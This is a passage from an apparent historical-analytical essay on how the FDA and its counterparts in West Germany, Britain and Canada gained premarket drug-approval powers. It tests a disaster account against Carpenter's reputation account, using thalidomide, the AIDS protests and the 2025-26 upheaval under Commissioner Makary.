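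Ellenbogen insisted that the bills were the department's and not the FDA's, although the agency had suggested many of the ideas. The FDA had little enthusiasm for some of the proposals, including government-approved common names for drugs, and he had to rewrite its draft comments on S. 1552 before the department could use them. This was bureaucratic entrepreneurship, but by several groups of officials, and a senator often competed with them.

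The claim that Congress rewarded success also has trouble explaining the sections on clinical trials. The FDA had done badly there, since it did not know how widely Merrell had distributed the drug, but Congress gave it more power anyway. Legislators may have blamed Merrell and the old law rather than the agency. Or they may have given little thought to the FDA's record and tried to prevent a repeat, as the disaster account would predict.

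The transfer of drug advertising to the FDA is better evidence for the reputation account. In 1938 the House insisted on leaving drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, and in the spring of 1962 the department still planned to regulate it by amending the commission's statute. The final Act gave the FDA control of advertising for prescription drugs. Outrage at thalidomide is a poor explanation for the transfer, because the drug had nothing to do with misleading advertisements. Legislators had apparently become more willing to trust the FDA with this job than in 1938. Kefauver's hearings may also explain the transfer, because they had exposed how poorly the advertisements were controlled.

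The first version of the bill suggests that this trust was limited before July. The committee had kept automatic clearance and denied inspectors information about company staff. After the story broke, it dropped automatic clearance and let inspectors check the qualifications of technical and professional employees. But senators learned from the same news that a drug had crippled thousands of babies and that an FDA official had kept it out of American pharmacies. We can't tell from the American record alone which fact influenced them more.

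### The 1963 rules on drug trials

The FDA published proposed rules for trials in August 1962, two months before Kennedy signed the Act. It issued the final rules in January 1963, backed by the new statute.

Before giving a new drug to people, a company now had to file details of its composition and manufacture, the results of animal tests, the qualifications of the investigators and a plan for the trials. The rules introduced the three phases of human testing. They also made it much harder for a company to present a sales campaign as an investigation, because officials would know which investigators had the drug and what they were supposed to be studying. The FDA put Kelsey in charge of the branch that reviewed these filings.

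The new Act gave officials firmer authority over trials, but the FDA had already proposed the trial rules under a power it had held since 1938. Thalidomide gave it a reason to use that power. A disaster can therefore increase an agency's effective power without a new statute, provided that an earlier law already grants the necessary authority.

Carpenter's reading fits this part of the history better than it fits the passage of the Act. The contents list of Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* has a chapter on thalidomide, Kelsey and "phased experiment" that covers 1961 to 1966 and treats the Act as one event in a longer period in which the agency's reputation and power "crystallized". Companies accepted the phases because the FDA controlled access to the market and its scientists had a workable plan for testing drugs, which Kelsey's fame made harder to attack.

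### The review of older drugs

Congress also had to decide what to do about the drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938. Kefauver's original bill had no transitional arrangements, and Ellenbogen pointed out that, read literally, it would have made thousands of drugs illegal until each had been cleared again. The committee's first version was too lenient, because a worthless drug could have stayed on sale indefinitely unless its maker changed the label's claims or the government proved in court that the label was misleading.

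The final Act added effectiveness to the definition of a new drug. It also let the FDA withdraw an older drug, after a two-year grace period, if its maker could not produce substantial evidence that it worked. This power was unusually strong because it applied the new standard to products that people had been buying legally for up to 24 years. H.R. 11581 already had its own transitional provision, so officials had thought about the problem of older drugs before the thalidomide headlines.

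The FDA did not have enough staff to carry out the review itself, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences, the country's most prestigious scientific body, to organise panels of experts to judge the drugs. A company contesting a verdict then had to argue with leading medical researchers as well as government officials. The FDA was borrowing the academy's technical reputation, which suggests that it did not think its own was sufficient.

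The review was slow, and Lehnhard described it as "still going on" in October 1973, eleven years after the Act. By the FDA's own count, the review had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective by 1984. Many of these would presumably have stayed on sale under the committee's first version, which suggests that the changes made after July 1962 had large effects on medicine even though they had little to do with thalidomide.

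### The Supreme Court's decisions of 1973

Manufacturers fought the review in court. The Act entitled a company to a hearing before the FDA withdrew its drug, and thousands of hearings would have brought the review to a halt. In 1970 the FDA issued rules that defined an adequate and well-controlled study. The requirements included a clear objective, a suitable method of choosing patients and a comparison with some kind of control. If a company could not point to such studies, the FDA would withdraw its drug without a hearing.

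In June 1973 the Supreme Court decided four cases on the FDA's powers over these older drugs. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, it upheld the 1970 rules and agreed that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company that plainly had no adequate evidence. The justices reasoned that the agency could not do its job if it had to hold a hearing over every doubtful product. But the Court also ruled that Hynson had offered enough evidence to deserve a hearing.

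The Court also narrowed the exemption from the new-drug rules for drugs that experts generally recognised as safe and effective. A manufacturer could previously argue that its drug qualified because doctors had trusted it for years. The Court held that this recognition had to rest on the same quality of evidence that the FDA would require to approve the drug, not just on doctors' good opinion of it.

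A related dispute concerned what Justice William Douglas called "me-too" drugs. Ellenbogen explains that companies had marketed these without applying to the FDA, because the drugs were similar or identical to ones it had already cleared. The companies assumed that their versions were no longer new. The Court ruled that the FDA could decide whether a drug was new, and that trial judges should not decide this first.

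Carpenter's contents list includes "judicial affirmations" among the ways the FDA's reputation and power became established between 1963 and 1986. Reputation may have helped, because judges are more willing to let an agency cut short a company's hearing if they believe its scientists are competent. But the decisions also had firm legal grounds. Congress had written "adequate and well-controlled" into the statute, and the Court could hardly let companies meet that requirement with testimonials. The practical argument about thousands of hearings also did not depend on the FDA's reputation.

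### What survives today

Most of the FDA's present control over new drugs dates from these eleven years. The agency gained the veto and the effectiveness requirement in 1962, the testing phases in 1963, and the power to reject plainly inadequate evidence without a hearing in 1970 and 1973. Only the duty to file an application and show that a drug is safe is older. According to a later commissioner quoted by RAPS, Larrick once said that only 1906 and 1938 mattered more to the agency than the day Kennedy signed the Act.

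Swann also describes two changes that the Act did not require. The FDA began to use committees of outside experts systematically, at first to help investigators apply the new requirements and later to advise on particular kinds of drug. The press gave the agency far more attention, and the public came to expect it to guarantee that medicines were reliable. Both changes fit the reputation account, since the first brought respected scientists into the FDA's decisions and the second made its mistakes more damaging.

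The FDA must approve a new drug before it can be sold, but the older system of notification still governs its first tests in people. A company files its plans with the agency and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects.

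## Do drug disasters bring strong premarket powers where the agency is weak?

When Congress strengthened the drug law in 1962, Frances Kelsey was already famous for keeping thalidomide out of American pharmacies. West Germany and Britain had no such official and far more victims. If public outrage is enough to create a strong regulator, both countries should have acted at least as quickly and firmly as Congress.

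Drug disasters did not bring strong premarket powers in West Germany or Britain. Britain did not require companies by law to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until 1968, and West Germany did not until 1976. This is some of the best evidence for the reputation account from outside the United States. But doctors' organisations and drug companies also strongly influenced the outcome, and a few cases from other industries fit the reputation account badly.

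### Sorting the cases

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask, for each case, whether a visible harm came shortly before the law and whether an established agency already policed the product. An established agency here means one with a record that legislators could judge. Having such a record is a crude substitute for having a good reputation, but it is easier to check.

Comparing the laws also requires a common measure. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish approval regulation, in which a regulator can veto a product, from rules that only require firms to run tests, report results or meet a standard.

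| | Established agency | No established agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Sulfanilamide, US: premarket notification, 1938. Thalidomide, US: premarket approval, 1962. Thalidomide, Canada: proof of effectiveness, 1963. Jamaica ginger (1930), dinitrophenol (1930s) and chloramphenicol (1950s), US: no new premarket power | Contaminated vaccine and antitoxin, US: licensing, 1902. Thalidomide, Britain: voluntary scheme, 1963, then approval, 1968. Thalidomide, West Germany: approval, 1976. Road deaths, US: makers certify their own cars, 1966 |
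| **No disaster** | Insulin (1941) and penicillin (1945), US: FDA certifies every batch. Food additives, US: premarket approval, 1958 | Aircraft, US: government certification, 1926 |

The FDA gained several premarket powers without a disaster. In 1941 Congress told it to test and certify every batch of insulin, because the University of Toronto had controlled quality through patents that were about to expire. In 1945 Congress did the same for penicillin, which the FDA had already been testing for the armed forces. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 went further and barred companies from adding a new substance to food until the FDA had accepted the evidence that it was safe. The amendment grew out of congressional hearings that began in 1950 on chemicals in food.

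The FDA gained premarket approval power over food additives four years before it gained the same power over drugs. Congress probably would not have given the agency this power, or its powers over insulin and penicillin, if it had thought the agency incompetent. But the insulin and penicillin powers were narrow, and manufacturers had good reason to want a government certificate.

### Thalidomide in West Germany

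Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957, without a prescription, under the name Contergan. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021), in *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, say that the drug damaged about 5,000 West German children, many of whom died young, and at least 10,000 worldwide. The United States had about 17 cases, so West Germany had roughly 300 times as many, with less than a third of the population.

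West Germany's first Medicines Act dates from May 1961 and took effect in August, before Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in November. It was therefore not a response to the disaster, although some writers have treated it as one. It does show what legislators thought of premarket review just before they learned what the drug had done.

The Act made companies register their branded medicines with the Federal Health Office, but the registration was a formality. According to the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Durchführung von Arzneimittelstudien an Heimkindern von 1949 bis 1975*, 2017), this was because the health committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, feared that a real review would delay new products and make German companies less competitive abroad. The opposition Social Democrats had wanted companies to hand over the records of their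 experiments and clinical trials, but the Act required only a report on the tests, and only when a drug contained a substance whose effects were not generally known.

In 1964, with the disaster fully public, parliament tightened the rules a little. A company registering a drug with a new ingredient had to file a detailed report on its laboratory and clinical tests, and declare in writing that it had tested the drug carefully enough by the scientific standards of the day. The Federal Health Office had to rely on these documents and could not run its own tests.

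The 1964 amendment did not define an adequate test, and the government instead referred companies to guidelines from private medical societies. The German Society for Internal Medicine opposed a binding code for clinical trials. It also thought doctors need not tell patients about remote risks, partly because it considered many patients too poorly educated to understand them. The German Pharmacological Society wanted stronger state control than parliament did, and suggested letting the authority hold up a drug if it doubted the test results.

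In the United States, a company had to convince officials that its drug was safe and effective, while in West Germany a company only had to assure officials there that it had done the tests.

West Germany's Federal Health Office gained the power to judge the content of an application in 1971, through a guideline from the health minister rather than a new statute. It could now check a company's results and ask for more documents if it had doubts, as the FDA's reviewers had done for decades under the 1938 Act.

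Full approval took several more years. According to Simon's *Das 2. Arzneimittelgesetz*, the ministry published a draft in December 1973, a bill followed in January 1975, both houses passed it unanimously in June 1976, and it took effect in January 1978. Under the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelrechts* (1975), the Federal Health Office's staff for this work was to rise from 78 to 216, with 59 of the 138 new posts for scientists.

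In its *History*, BfArM, the present German drug agency, calls the thalidomide disaster "pivotal" for the introduction of licensing. In the reasons printed with the 1975 bill, the government cited thalidomide to justify official testing guidelines and a compensation fund for people injured by medicines. But it justified the approval requirement mainly by a 1965 European Community directive, which barred companies from selling a branded medicine without a member state's authorisation. West Germany had a treaty obligation to put the directive into national law.

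Many writers describe the directive itself as a reaction to thalidomide, so the disaster may have influenced the German law through the directive, though this took almost fifteen years. A criminal trial of Grünenthal employees kept thalidomide in the news from 1968 to 1970, but parliament did not pass an approval law until six years later, so public anger alone is a poor explanation for the law's timing.

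### Doctors, industry and the state

The Federal Health Office had little record as a drug regulator, but the drug industry, doctors and pharmacists had high social standing. Until 1961 West Germans saw drug control as a matter for these groups, the medical historian Heiko Stoff writes in a 2026 review of Niklas Lenhard-Schramm's book *Die Duogynon-Affäre*. The thalidomide scandal called this arrangement into question, but state authorities gained a larger role in practice only when the new law took effect in 1978.

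The West German case supports Carpenter's theory that regulatory power comes from reputation, though there the reputation belonged to the state's rivals, the medical societies. In 1964, legislators left the standards for drug testing to these societies because they trusted them, much as members of Congress came to trust the FDA.

Thalidomide damaged that trust. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn describe a crisis of faith in medical authority and in the safety of drugs. Yet the state did not gain control in the 1960s, when doctors and companies were losing respect, probably because no other body was ready to take over. This suggests that power does not simply follow reputation. Building a regulator meant hiring scores of scientists, and the government did not propose to do that until 1975.

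Industry influence is a simpler explanation, though the industry's attitude may have mattered more than its size. According to Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, West Germany had the second largest drug industry in the world and a government that was friendly to it. But the United States had the largest industry and passed the strictest law. American companies had accepted by June 1962 that they needed some kind of law, because Senator Kefauver's hearings had embarrassed them. West German companies had less reason to make concessions to legislators who were worried about drug exports.

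German control was stronger for serums and vaccines. The Paul Ehrlich Institute, which began in 1896 as a centre for studying and testing serums, became an independent federal authority in 1972 with the power to approve serums and vaccines, four years before the general drug law. This fits the reputation account, because an institution with more than 70 years of expertise got a veto first. But serums and vaccines also vary more from batch to batch than ordinary drugs, so the case for state testing was stronger.

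The state's weakness mattered again with Duogynon, a hormone product that the Berlin company Schering sold as a pregnancy test. In 1967 a British paediatrician reported in *Nature* that such tests might cause birth defects, which scientists still dispute. Sweden banned them in 1972, Norway in 1973 and the United States in 1975. In West Germany the medical association's drug commission gave its first official warning in 1978, and Schering itself took the product off the market in 1981.

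### Britain's voluntary committee

Thalidomide was on sale in Britain from 1958 to 1961. The number of British victims is less certain than the number of German victims. The figure of about 2,000 affected births, with around half the babies dying within months, appears in Knowledge (XXG), a weak source that copies Wikipedia.

The British government had also been reluctant to offend the drug industry. According to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of one painkiller, officials in the early 1950s wondered whether new medicines were worth what the National Health Service paid for them. They decided against regulating costs, partly because drugs were a valuable export. The government was nevertheless debating drug law internally before the thalidomide disaster. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* says thalidomide brought this debate into public view,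 much as it did for Kefauver's bill.

In 1963 the British government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, a panel of medical experts with no legal power over companies. The industry's trade associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients or sell it without the committee's agreement. This gave the committee effective power, presumably helped by the experts' medical standing and by the fact that a company defying them would have had to sell to a government-run health service.

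According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, Britain's Medicines Act of 1968 meant that a company now needed a certificate before it ran a clinical trial and a licence before it sold a new drug. Reviewers had to consider whether the drug worked as well as whether it was safe. The government kept its cooperative relationship with companies, and the British approach to effectiveness was more flexible than the American one, giving doctors more freedom to judge what was best for their patients.

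The Act took effect only in 1971, when a new Medicines Division with a full-time scientific staff began to administer it. By then drug companies had spent years submitting their products to a committee they could legally have ignored. The Act made this practice compulsory, a much smaller change than West Germany had to make in 1976. Britain's experience suggests that officials can begin to build a record without a statute, as long as companies prefer a voluntary scheme to the law they might otherwise face.

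The new law applied only to new drugs, so thousands of existing products stayed on sale without review, including Primodos, the British name for Duogynon. In 1975, in response to another European directive, the government set up a committee to review the older drugs, and it finished in 1990. The American law of 1962 had made companies prove that their existing drugs worked, although the FDA was also slow to enforce this.

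| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children harmed by thalidomide | About 17 | About 2,000 (uncertain) | About 5,000 |
| First response | Premarket approval, 1962 | Voluntary committee, 1963 | Detailed test reports, 1964 |
| Law requiring proof that drugs work | 1962 | 1968, in force 1971 | 1976, in force 1978 |
| Drugs already on sale | Had to meet the new standard | Exempt at first | Could rely on existing scientific evidence |

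### Canada's regulator let the drug through

Canada, unlike Britain and West Germany, had a drug agency that had examined thalidomide and let it go on sale, so it can show what happens when an agency is to blame. The Food and Drug Directorate allowed sales in 1961, and companies kept selling the drug until March 1962, about three months after the German withdrawal. More than a hundred Canadian children were injured.

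The Canadian government still strengthened the Directorate's powers. By 1963, new regulations required companies to file information with officials before testing a drug on people, and to provide substantial evidence that a new drug worked. The Directorate had failed, yet it received powers much like the FDA's within about a year of the FDA.

This fits poorly with the reputation account, which predicts that a failed agency will gain less, but the disaster account explains it easily. A defender of Carpenter could reply that Canada was copying its neighbour, so the FDA's reputation explains the result. That is plausible, because Canadian officials could consult the American law and many of the same companies sold drugs in both countries. But the reputation account is hard to test if a failed agency's success can be explained by another agency's reputation.

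### American disasters that brought no new premarket power

Before sulfanilamide, the FDA had already dealt with a poisoning that had more victims. Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine, was popular during Prohibition because of its very high alcohol content. In 1930 two Boston men sold a batch to which they had added an industrial chemical to get past a government test. The chemical paralysed the feet and legs of tens of thousands of people. The two men received suspended prison sentences and a small fine.

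Congress did not give the FDA any power to review medicines before sale. Many of the victims were poor men who had bought the medicine for its alcohol, so they got less sympathy than the children who died from the elixir. The adulteration was also already illegal, so the problem looked like a crime rather than a gap in the law. Nobody had a bill ready either, since the FDA did not start drafting a replacement for the 1906 Act until 1933.

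Dinitrophenol is a better test, because a 1933 reform bill was before Congress while the drug was injuring people. After researchers at Stanford University reported in 1933 that the chemical caused rapid weight loss, companies sold it widely as a slimming drug. Some users went blind with cataracts and others died. The 1906 Act covered drugs for treating disease, and the government did not consider obesity a disease, so the FDA could do very little. The bill would have let officials seize such drugs, but the injuries did not lead Congress to pass it. They occurred one at a time over several years, and many of the victims had taken the drug to improve their looks.

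The antibiotic chloramphenicol, which the company Parke, Davis introduced in 1949, caused a rare and often fatal failure of the bone marrow. When reports of this multiplied in 1952, the FDA consulted the National Research Council, decided that the drug's benefits in serious infections were worth the risk, and left it on sale with a stronger warning. Many doctors kept prescribing it for minor infections. Congress had little reason to pass a law, because the FDA already certified chloramphenicol batch by batch and could have kept it off the market.

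The three cases have different explanations, but they all count against the simple disaster account. A large number of victims does not produce a law by itself, even when an established agency could take on the new power. The cases also count a little against the reputation account, since the FDA had the same officials and much the same standing during the dinitrophenol injuries as it did when the elixir killed people.

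### Aircraft and cars

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave strong premarket powers to an agency that did not yet exist and so had no reputation. A plane could not legally fly in interstate commerce until the Department of Commerce had certified it as airworthy. The department set up an Aeronautics Branch to do this, and the branch approved its first aircraft design in March 1927.

Aircraft manufacturers wanted the law. Crashes by stunt pilots in worn-out military planes had frightened the public, and manufacturers thought that passengers, insurers and investors would stay away until the government vouched for their products. The navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm in 1925, which put aviation policy in the news, but this disaster was at most a small part of the cause, because it was a military accident and the industry had been asking for federal regulation for years.

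If a parent department's prestige counts, the reputation theory loses most of its ability to predict which agencies will gain power, because every new agency belongs to some department with a past. Defending the theory by pointing out that the Secretary of Commerce was Herbert Hoover, one of the most admired administrators in the country, runs into this problem.

Forty years later, Congress gave another new agency powers over cars. By 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book accusing car makers of neglecting safety, and in March 1966 the head of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law that September. Carpenter and Sin mention the Nader case in *Policy Tragedy and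 the Emergence of Regulation* as an example of the usual story about disasters, but say only that it "purportedly" led to the regulations.

The new agency could set compulsory safety standards, but it did not approve cars before sale. Each maker certified that its own cars met the standards, and officials could test them afterwards. This was a weak law compared with approval regulation. It partly supports the reputation account, because an agency without a record received limited power. Yet Congress created the agency from nothing during a scandal and gave it authority over one of the country's biggest industries, which that account would not predict.

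Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make approval regulation practical, such as an identifiable product, a manageable number of firms and tests that officials can observe. These conditions help explain why aircraft certification worked, but not why cars escaped approval regulation, since a few large companies made most American cars and a car model is as easy to identify as a type of plane. The makers' attitudes are a better explanation, because aircraft makers needed the government's approval to win customers, while car makers were already selling millions of cars a year without it.

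### The timing of the laws and their strength

An established agency seems to make legislation faster. Congress acted eight months after the elixir deaths and eleven months after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. Britain took about seven years after the withdrawal to legislate, and West Germany took almost fifteen. The number of victims made no obvious difference, since West Germany had the most and was the slowest.

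The reason may have little to do with reputation. An established agency has lawyers who can draft a bill, staff who can enforce it and officials who already know what is wrong with the old law. Legislators can use these even if they don't admire the agency. The FDA had also been able to hold up new drugs since 1938, so in 1962 Congress was strengthening a system that Britain and West Germany still had to build. The fairer comparison is with 1937, when the United States had no premarket control over ordinary drugs either. Congress still moved faster than West Germany, and gave officials more power in 1938 than West German officials had in 1964.

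The link between an established agency and a strong law is looser. The FDA's drug powers fit it well, and so do the weaknesses of the British and German responses. But the vaccine law of 1902 and the aircraft law of 1926 gave new regulators the power to license products, and in both cases important manufacturers supported regulation. Industry support or resistance predicts the strength of these laws about as well as the agency's standing does. That support may also depend partly on the agency's standing, because companies are more willing to accept a regulator they think is competent.

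This evidence comes from about a dozen cases, and historians remember many of them because a famous law followed. Poisonings that led to nothing, like Jamaica ginger, are much easier to forget, so there are probably more of them than the table shows, which would make disasters look more powerful than they are. The table also depends on debatable choices. For example, the Federal Health Office was nine years old in 1961. If it counts as an established agency, West Germany moves to the other column and becomes strong evidence against the reputation account.

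The cases are also not independent. Lawmakers in other countries could study the American law of 1962, and the West German government presented its 1975 bill as an alignment with international standards. Some of the strength of the later European laws may therefore reflect American experience rather than domestic events.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about agencies that were themselves at fault. An established regulator had let the harmful drug through in only two cases, thalidomide in Canada and chloramphenicol in the United States. Canada's regulator gained power and the FDA kept the power it had, but two cases are too few to show how much a damaged reputation weakens an agency.

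## What happens to the FDA's power when its reputation falls?

If the FDA's power comes mainly from its reputation, the agency should lose power when people stop trusting it. The Welch scandal of 1960 did not reduce its power over new drugs, but Welch ran only the antibiotics division. The AIDS protests of the late 1980s and the upheaval of 2025 and 2026 threatened the whole agency, so they are better tests.

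A damaged reputation can also change how an agency uses its remaining power, because officials try to avoid the mistakes people blame them for.

### The cost of each mistake

The FDA gets far more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because the harm is easier to see. The victims of a harmful drug have doctors and lawyers, and journalists can interview them. Patients who die waiting for a good drug mostly look like ordinary victims of their disease, and often nobody knows the drug would have saved them.

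Suppose the agency loses B in reputation when it approves a harmful drug and D when it delays a good one. If a drug has probability p of being harmful, the agency loses pB on average by approving it and (1 − p)D by delaying it. The agency loses less by approving the drug when pB < (1 − p)D, or p < D/(B + D).

| Cost of approving a bad drug (B) | Cost of delaying a good drug (D) | The agency approves if the chance of harm is below |
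|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% |

When B is 9 and D is 1, the agency approves a drug with a 7 per cent chance of being harmful. If a scandal then raises B to 19, the agency refuses the same drug on the same evidence.

B and D measure blame, which may not match the harm to patients. If missing a good drug harms patients as much as taking a bad one, the best threshold for them is 50 per cent. Suppose the agency instead uses 10 per cent and faces a hundred drugs, each with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. It refuses them all, so patients miss about 80 good drugs to avoid about 20 bad ones. But if a bad drug does nine times as much damage as a delay, 10 per cent is the right threshold for patients too.

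The last row of the table shows what happens when patients organise and make delay more embarrassing. A fall in reputation can therefore make the FDA stricter or more lenient, depending on which mistake people are angry about. Marginal Revolution similarly concludes from Carpenter's book that concern for reputation can make the agency too lenient at some times and too strict at others.

### Waiting for better evidence

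The threshold treats approval as a single decision on fixed evidence, but reviewers can also ask for more data and decide later. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) gives a mathematical model of a regulator that watches a drug's trials and chooses when to stop waiting and decide.

The regulator in the model knows how well the drug works but not how dangerous it is. The drug's danger, μ, is the rate at which it would harm people once on sale. The harm seen in trials reflects this rate plus random noise, so reviewers update their estimate as results arrive and become more certain the longer the trials run. Carpenter assumes that approval is irreversible as far as reputation is concerned, because recalling a drug shows everyone that the agency was wrong to approve it.

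When the regulator approves a drug, it gains a political benefit, A, from the patients and the company that wanted it. It then loses reputation at a rate μ, which measures the drug's danger, for as long as the drug is on sale. If the regulator discounts the future at a rate δ, the total loss is worth μ/δ today. A regulator that knew μ would therefore approve any drug for which μ was below δA. If A is 100 and δ is 10 per cent, the limit is 10.

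A regulator that is still unsure about μ should be stricter. An estimate of 9 is below the limit of 10, but more trials might show that μ is 14, and approval can't be undone. The regulator therefore waits until its estimate is some way below 10, and the gap it requires shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates.

So delay is sometimes sensible even for a regulator that does not mind uncertainty for its own sake. Very quick approvals are rare in the model. The model's regulator has no option to reject a drug, but it never approves some drugs because their estimated danger never falls far enough. Carpenter compares this with the FDA's practice of calling a drug "not approvable" and letting the company come back with more data.

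The model also predicts faster approval when the payoff is bigger. The payoff grows with the number of patients and the number of relatives, friends and other allies who lobby for them. It is smaller if patients already have a drug that helps.

### An agency protecting itself?

Henry Miller, a former FDA official, argues in Issues in Science and Technology that fear of blame has made the agency much too cautious. He points out that over about 20 years companies had to include more trials, patients and procedures in their applications, while the average trial grew longer and the cost of developing a drug rose sharply. A high B would produce this pattern, but companies may need bigger trials for other reasons, such as detecting a small improvement over an existing drug.

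Miller also describes an experiment of 1992–94 in which the FDA paid the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit consultancy, to review five supplements to drug applications. Each review took two to four months, at a cost of $20,000 to $70,000, and Mitre agreed with the FDA's own staff every time. Miller takes this as evidence that outsiders can do the work quickly and cheaply. But the agreement counts against his other argument, that fear of blame distorts the staff's judgement. If it did, Mitre should sometimes have been more lenient, because it had less to lose from a bad approval. Five supplements are too few to settle the matter.

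In his review in Reason, Keith Whittington interprets the history as one of officials extending their own reach. He writes that in 1987 a hint that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about Genentech's first blockbuster drug cut the company's value by a quarter overnight. But he also says that officials fear blame for delaying promising cancer drugs, and that a drug tends to move faster when Congress or national newspapers take an interest in it. These pressures mean that the agency does not protect itself only by saying no.

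The best reply to both critics is that the same decisions usually protect both patients and the agency's reputation, as long as people can see the agency's mistakes. Waiting for evidence also helps patients, whatever the reviewers' motives, so delay alone does not prove that officials are selfish. The critics have a stronger case when the public cannot see who was harmed by delay, because the agency then has little reason of its own to hurry.

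### Less trusted but more powerful

By 2010 Carpenter and Miller agreed that the FDA's reputation had declined, but they disagreed about its power. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the public still trusted the agency on the whole, "though not as much as it used to". In his book he argued that its power had also declined, and linked this to a political shift to the right and a 1997 law that changed how the FDA worked. Miller answered that the 1997 law mostly put existing FDA practice into law, and that the agency's powers had since grown. Congress had let officials dictate the wording of labels, require further trials after approval, and impose safety conditions that could severely limit a drug's sales.

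Miller is right about statutory authority. Congress passed much of this in a 2007 drug safety law, three years after the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA had approved, came off the market because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. As in Canada after thalidomide, legislators strengthened a regulator that had let a harmful drug through. Carpenter may still have been right about effective power, since he was also considering the growing influence of global drug companies, but effective power is much harder to measure.

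### The AIDS protests

In the late 1980s, the patients who suffered from delays in drug approval became very visible. FDA rules in effect since June 1987 already let some seriously ill people obtain drugs that were still in trials. By the FDA's account, seven experimental treatments had since then reached patients with AIDS, cancer, Parkinson's disease and other serious conditions.

Activists wanted much more, and on 11 October 1988 the campaign group ACT UP and its allies surrounded the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500, while The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, a report from the time, puts it at 1,000 and says the protesters shut the agency for the day. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) describes a handbook of more than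 forty pages that explained the approval process to ordinary picketers.

ACT UP wanted the FDA to make faster decisions, not to give up its veto. It said it was not asking for drugs without evidence of safety or efficacy, and argued that the agency could meet many of its demands under existing law. When the FDA announced a quicker approval procedure that month, some advocates worried that it was going too far. The Los Angeles Times article *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* quotes one who hoped that officials were not "throwing up their hands". The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force preferred to expand the 1987 programme, because doctors could dispense a drug with little control once it was on the market.

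The agency kept changing its rules. From 1989, about 16,000 people with AIDS received the drug ddI outside the main trials, under the Parallel Track program. In 1992 Commissioner David Kessler issued rules for "accelerated approval", which let the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, if the company kept studying it.

Some activists later regretted the speed. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* says that ddI turned out to have only a modest benefit, and that its side effects included nerve damage and, rarely, fatal inflammation of the pancreas. The group thought a much larger trial would have given the answer in six months instead of three years. According to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*, the group's members also doubted the FDA's plan to rush through protease inhibitors, the next type of HIV drug. The Nation's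 *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* objects to groups that now cite the protests to demand further deregulation.

Carpenter calls the faster approval of AIDS drugs the most visible case of the FDA responding to organised patients. The protests raised D in the threshold. If B stays at 9 and D rises from 1 to 3, the agency will accept a 25 per cent chance of harm instead of 10 per cent.

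Politicians who wanted less regulation also pushed for speed, so protest was not the only cause. The 1987 rules came more than a year before the demonstration in Rockville. The Nation's 1988 report quotes a critic who called the new procedure "the Bush initiative", after the vice president, and Treatment Action Group suspects that Bush, by then president, may have prodded Kessler in 1992.

The FDA lost very little power in these years. It made the changes through its own regulations, still decided which drugs could go on sale, and gained a new way to make companies continue research after approval. Its critics had lost faith in its speed and compassion, but they still wanted somebody to judge whether the drugs worked. This may be why a serious threat to its moral reputation changed its behaviour without much weakening its authority.

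### Cuts and disputed decisions, 2025–26

The Senate confirmed Marty Makary, a surgeon from Johns Hopkins University, as FDA commissioner on 25 March 2025. A week later, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, carried out mass firings. The NPR report *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (KIOS, 2026) says the firings left hundreds of posts vacant. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump says FDA Commissioner Makary is out* says that thousands of employees were forced out during Makary's tenure, and that the agency had five vaccine chiefs within a year.

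The cuts damaged the agency's capacity as well as its reputation. A senior official told CBS News that many veteran scientists had left (*Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions*). A new voucher scheme to fast-track selected drugs then put "virtually impossible levels of work" on the remaining divisions. Lawmakers worried that the scheme could let political favouritism into drug reviews.

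Several decisions made the agency look unpredictable:

- Early in 2026 it refused to accept Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, because of the control group in one study, then changed its mind within days.
- It removed long-standing warnings from some hormone treatments without the usual meeting of outside advisers.
- It rejected a cancer drug from the company Replimune, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page called for Makary's removal.

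Drug companies rarely criticise an agency that can block their products. But according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary to resign, capping turbulent tenure*, they were now complaining openly about inconsistent standards and about leaders who overruled career scientists.

A dispute over fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, which the FDA regulates under a separate tobacco law, ended Makary's tenure. He had refused to authorise them. President Trump rebuked him in early May 2026, the FDA authorised some flavoured products days later, and Makary resigned on 12 May. One source told CBS News that other members of the administration had forced the authorisation on him. In 2011 the Health Secretary publicly overruled the FDA on the Plan B pill, whereas in 2026 the agency itself issued a decision that its commissioner reportedly opposed.

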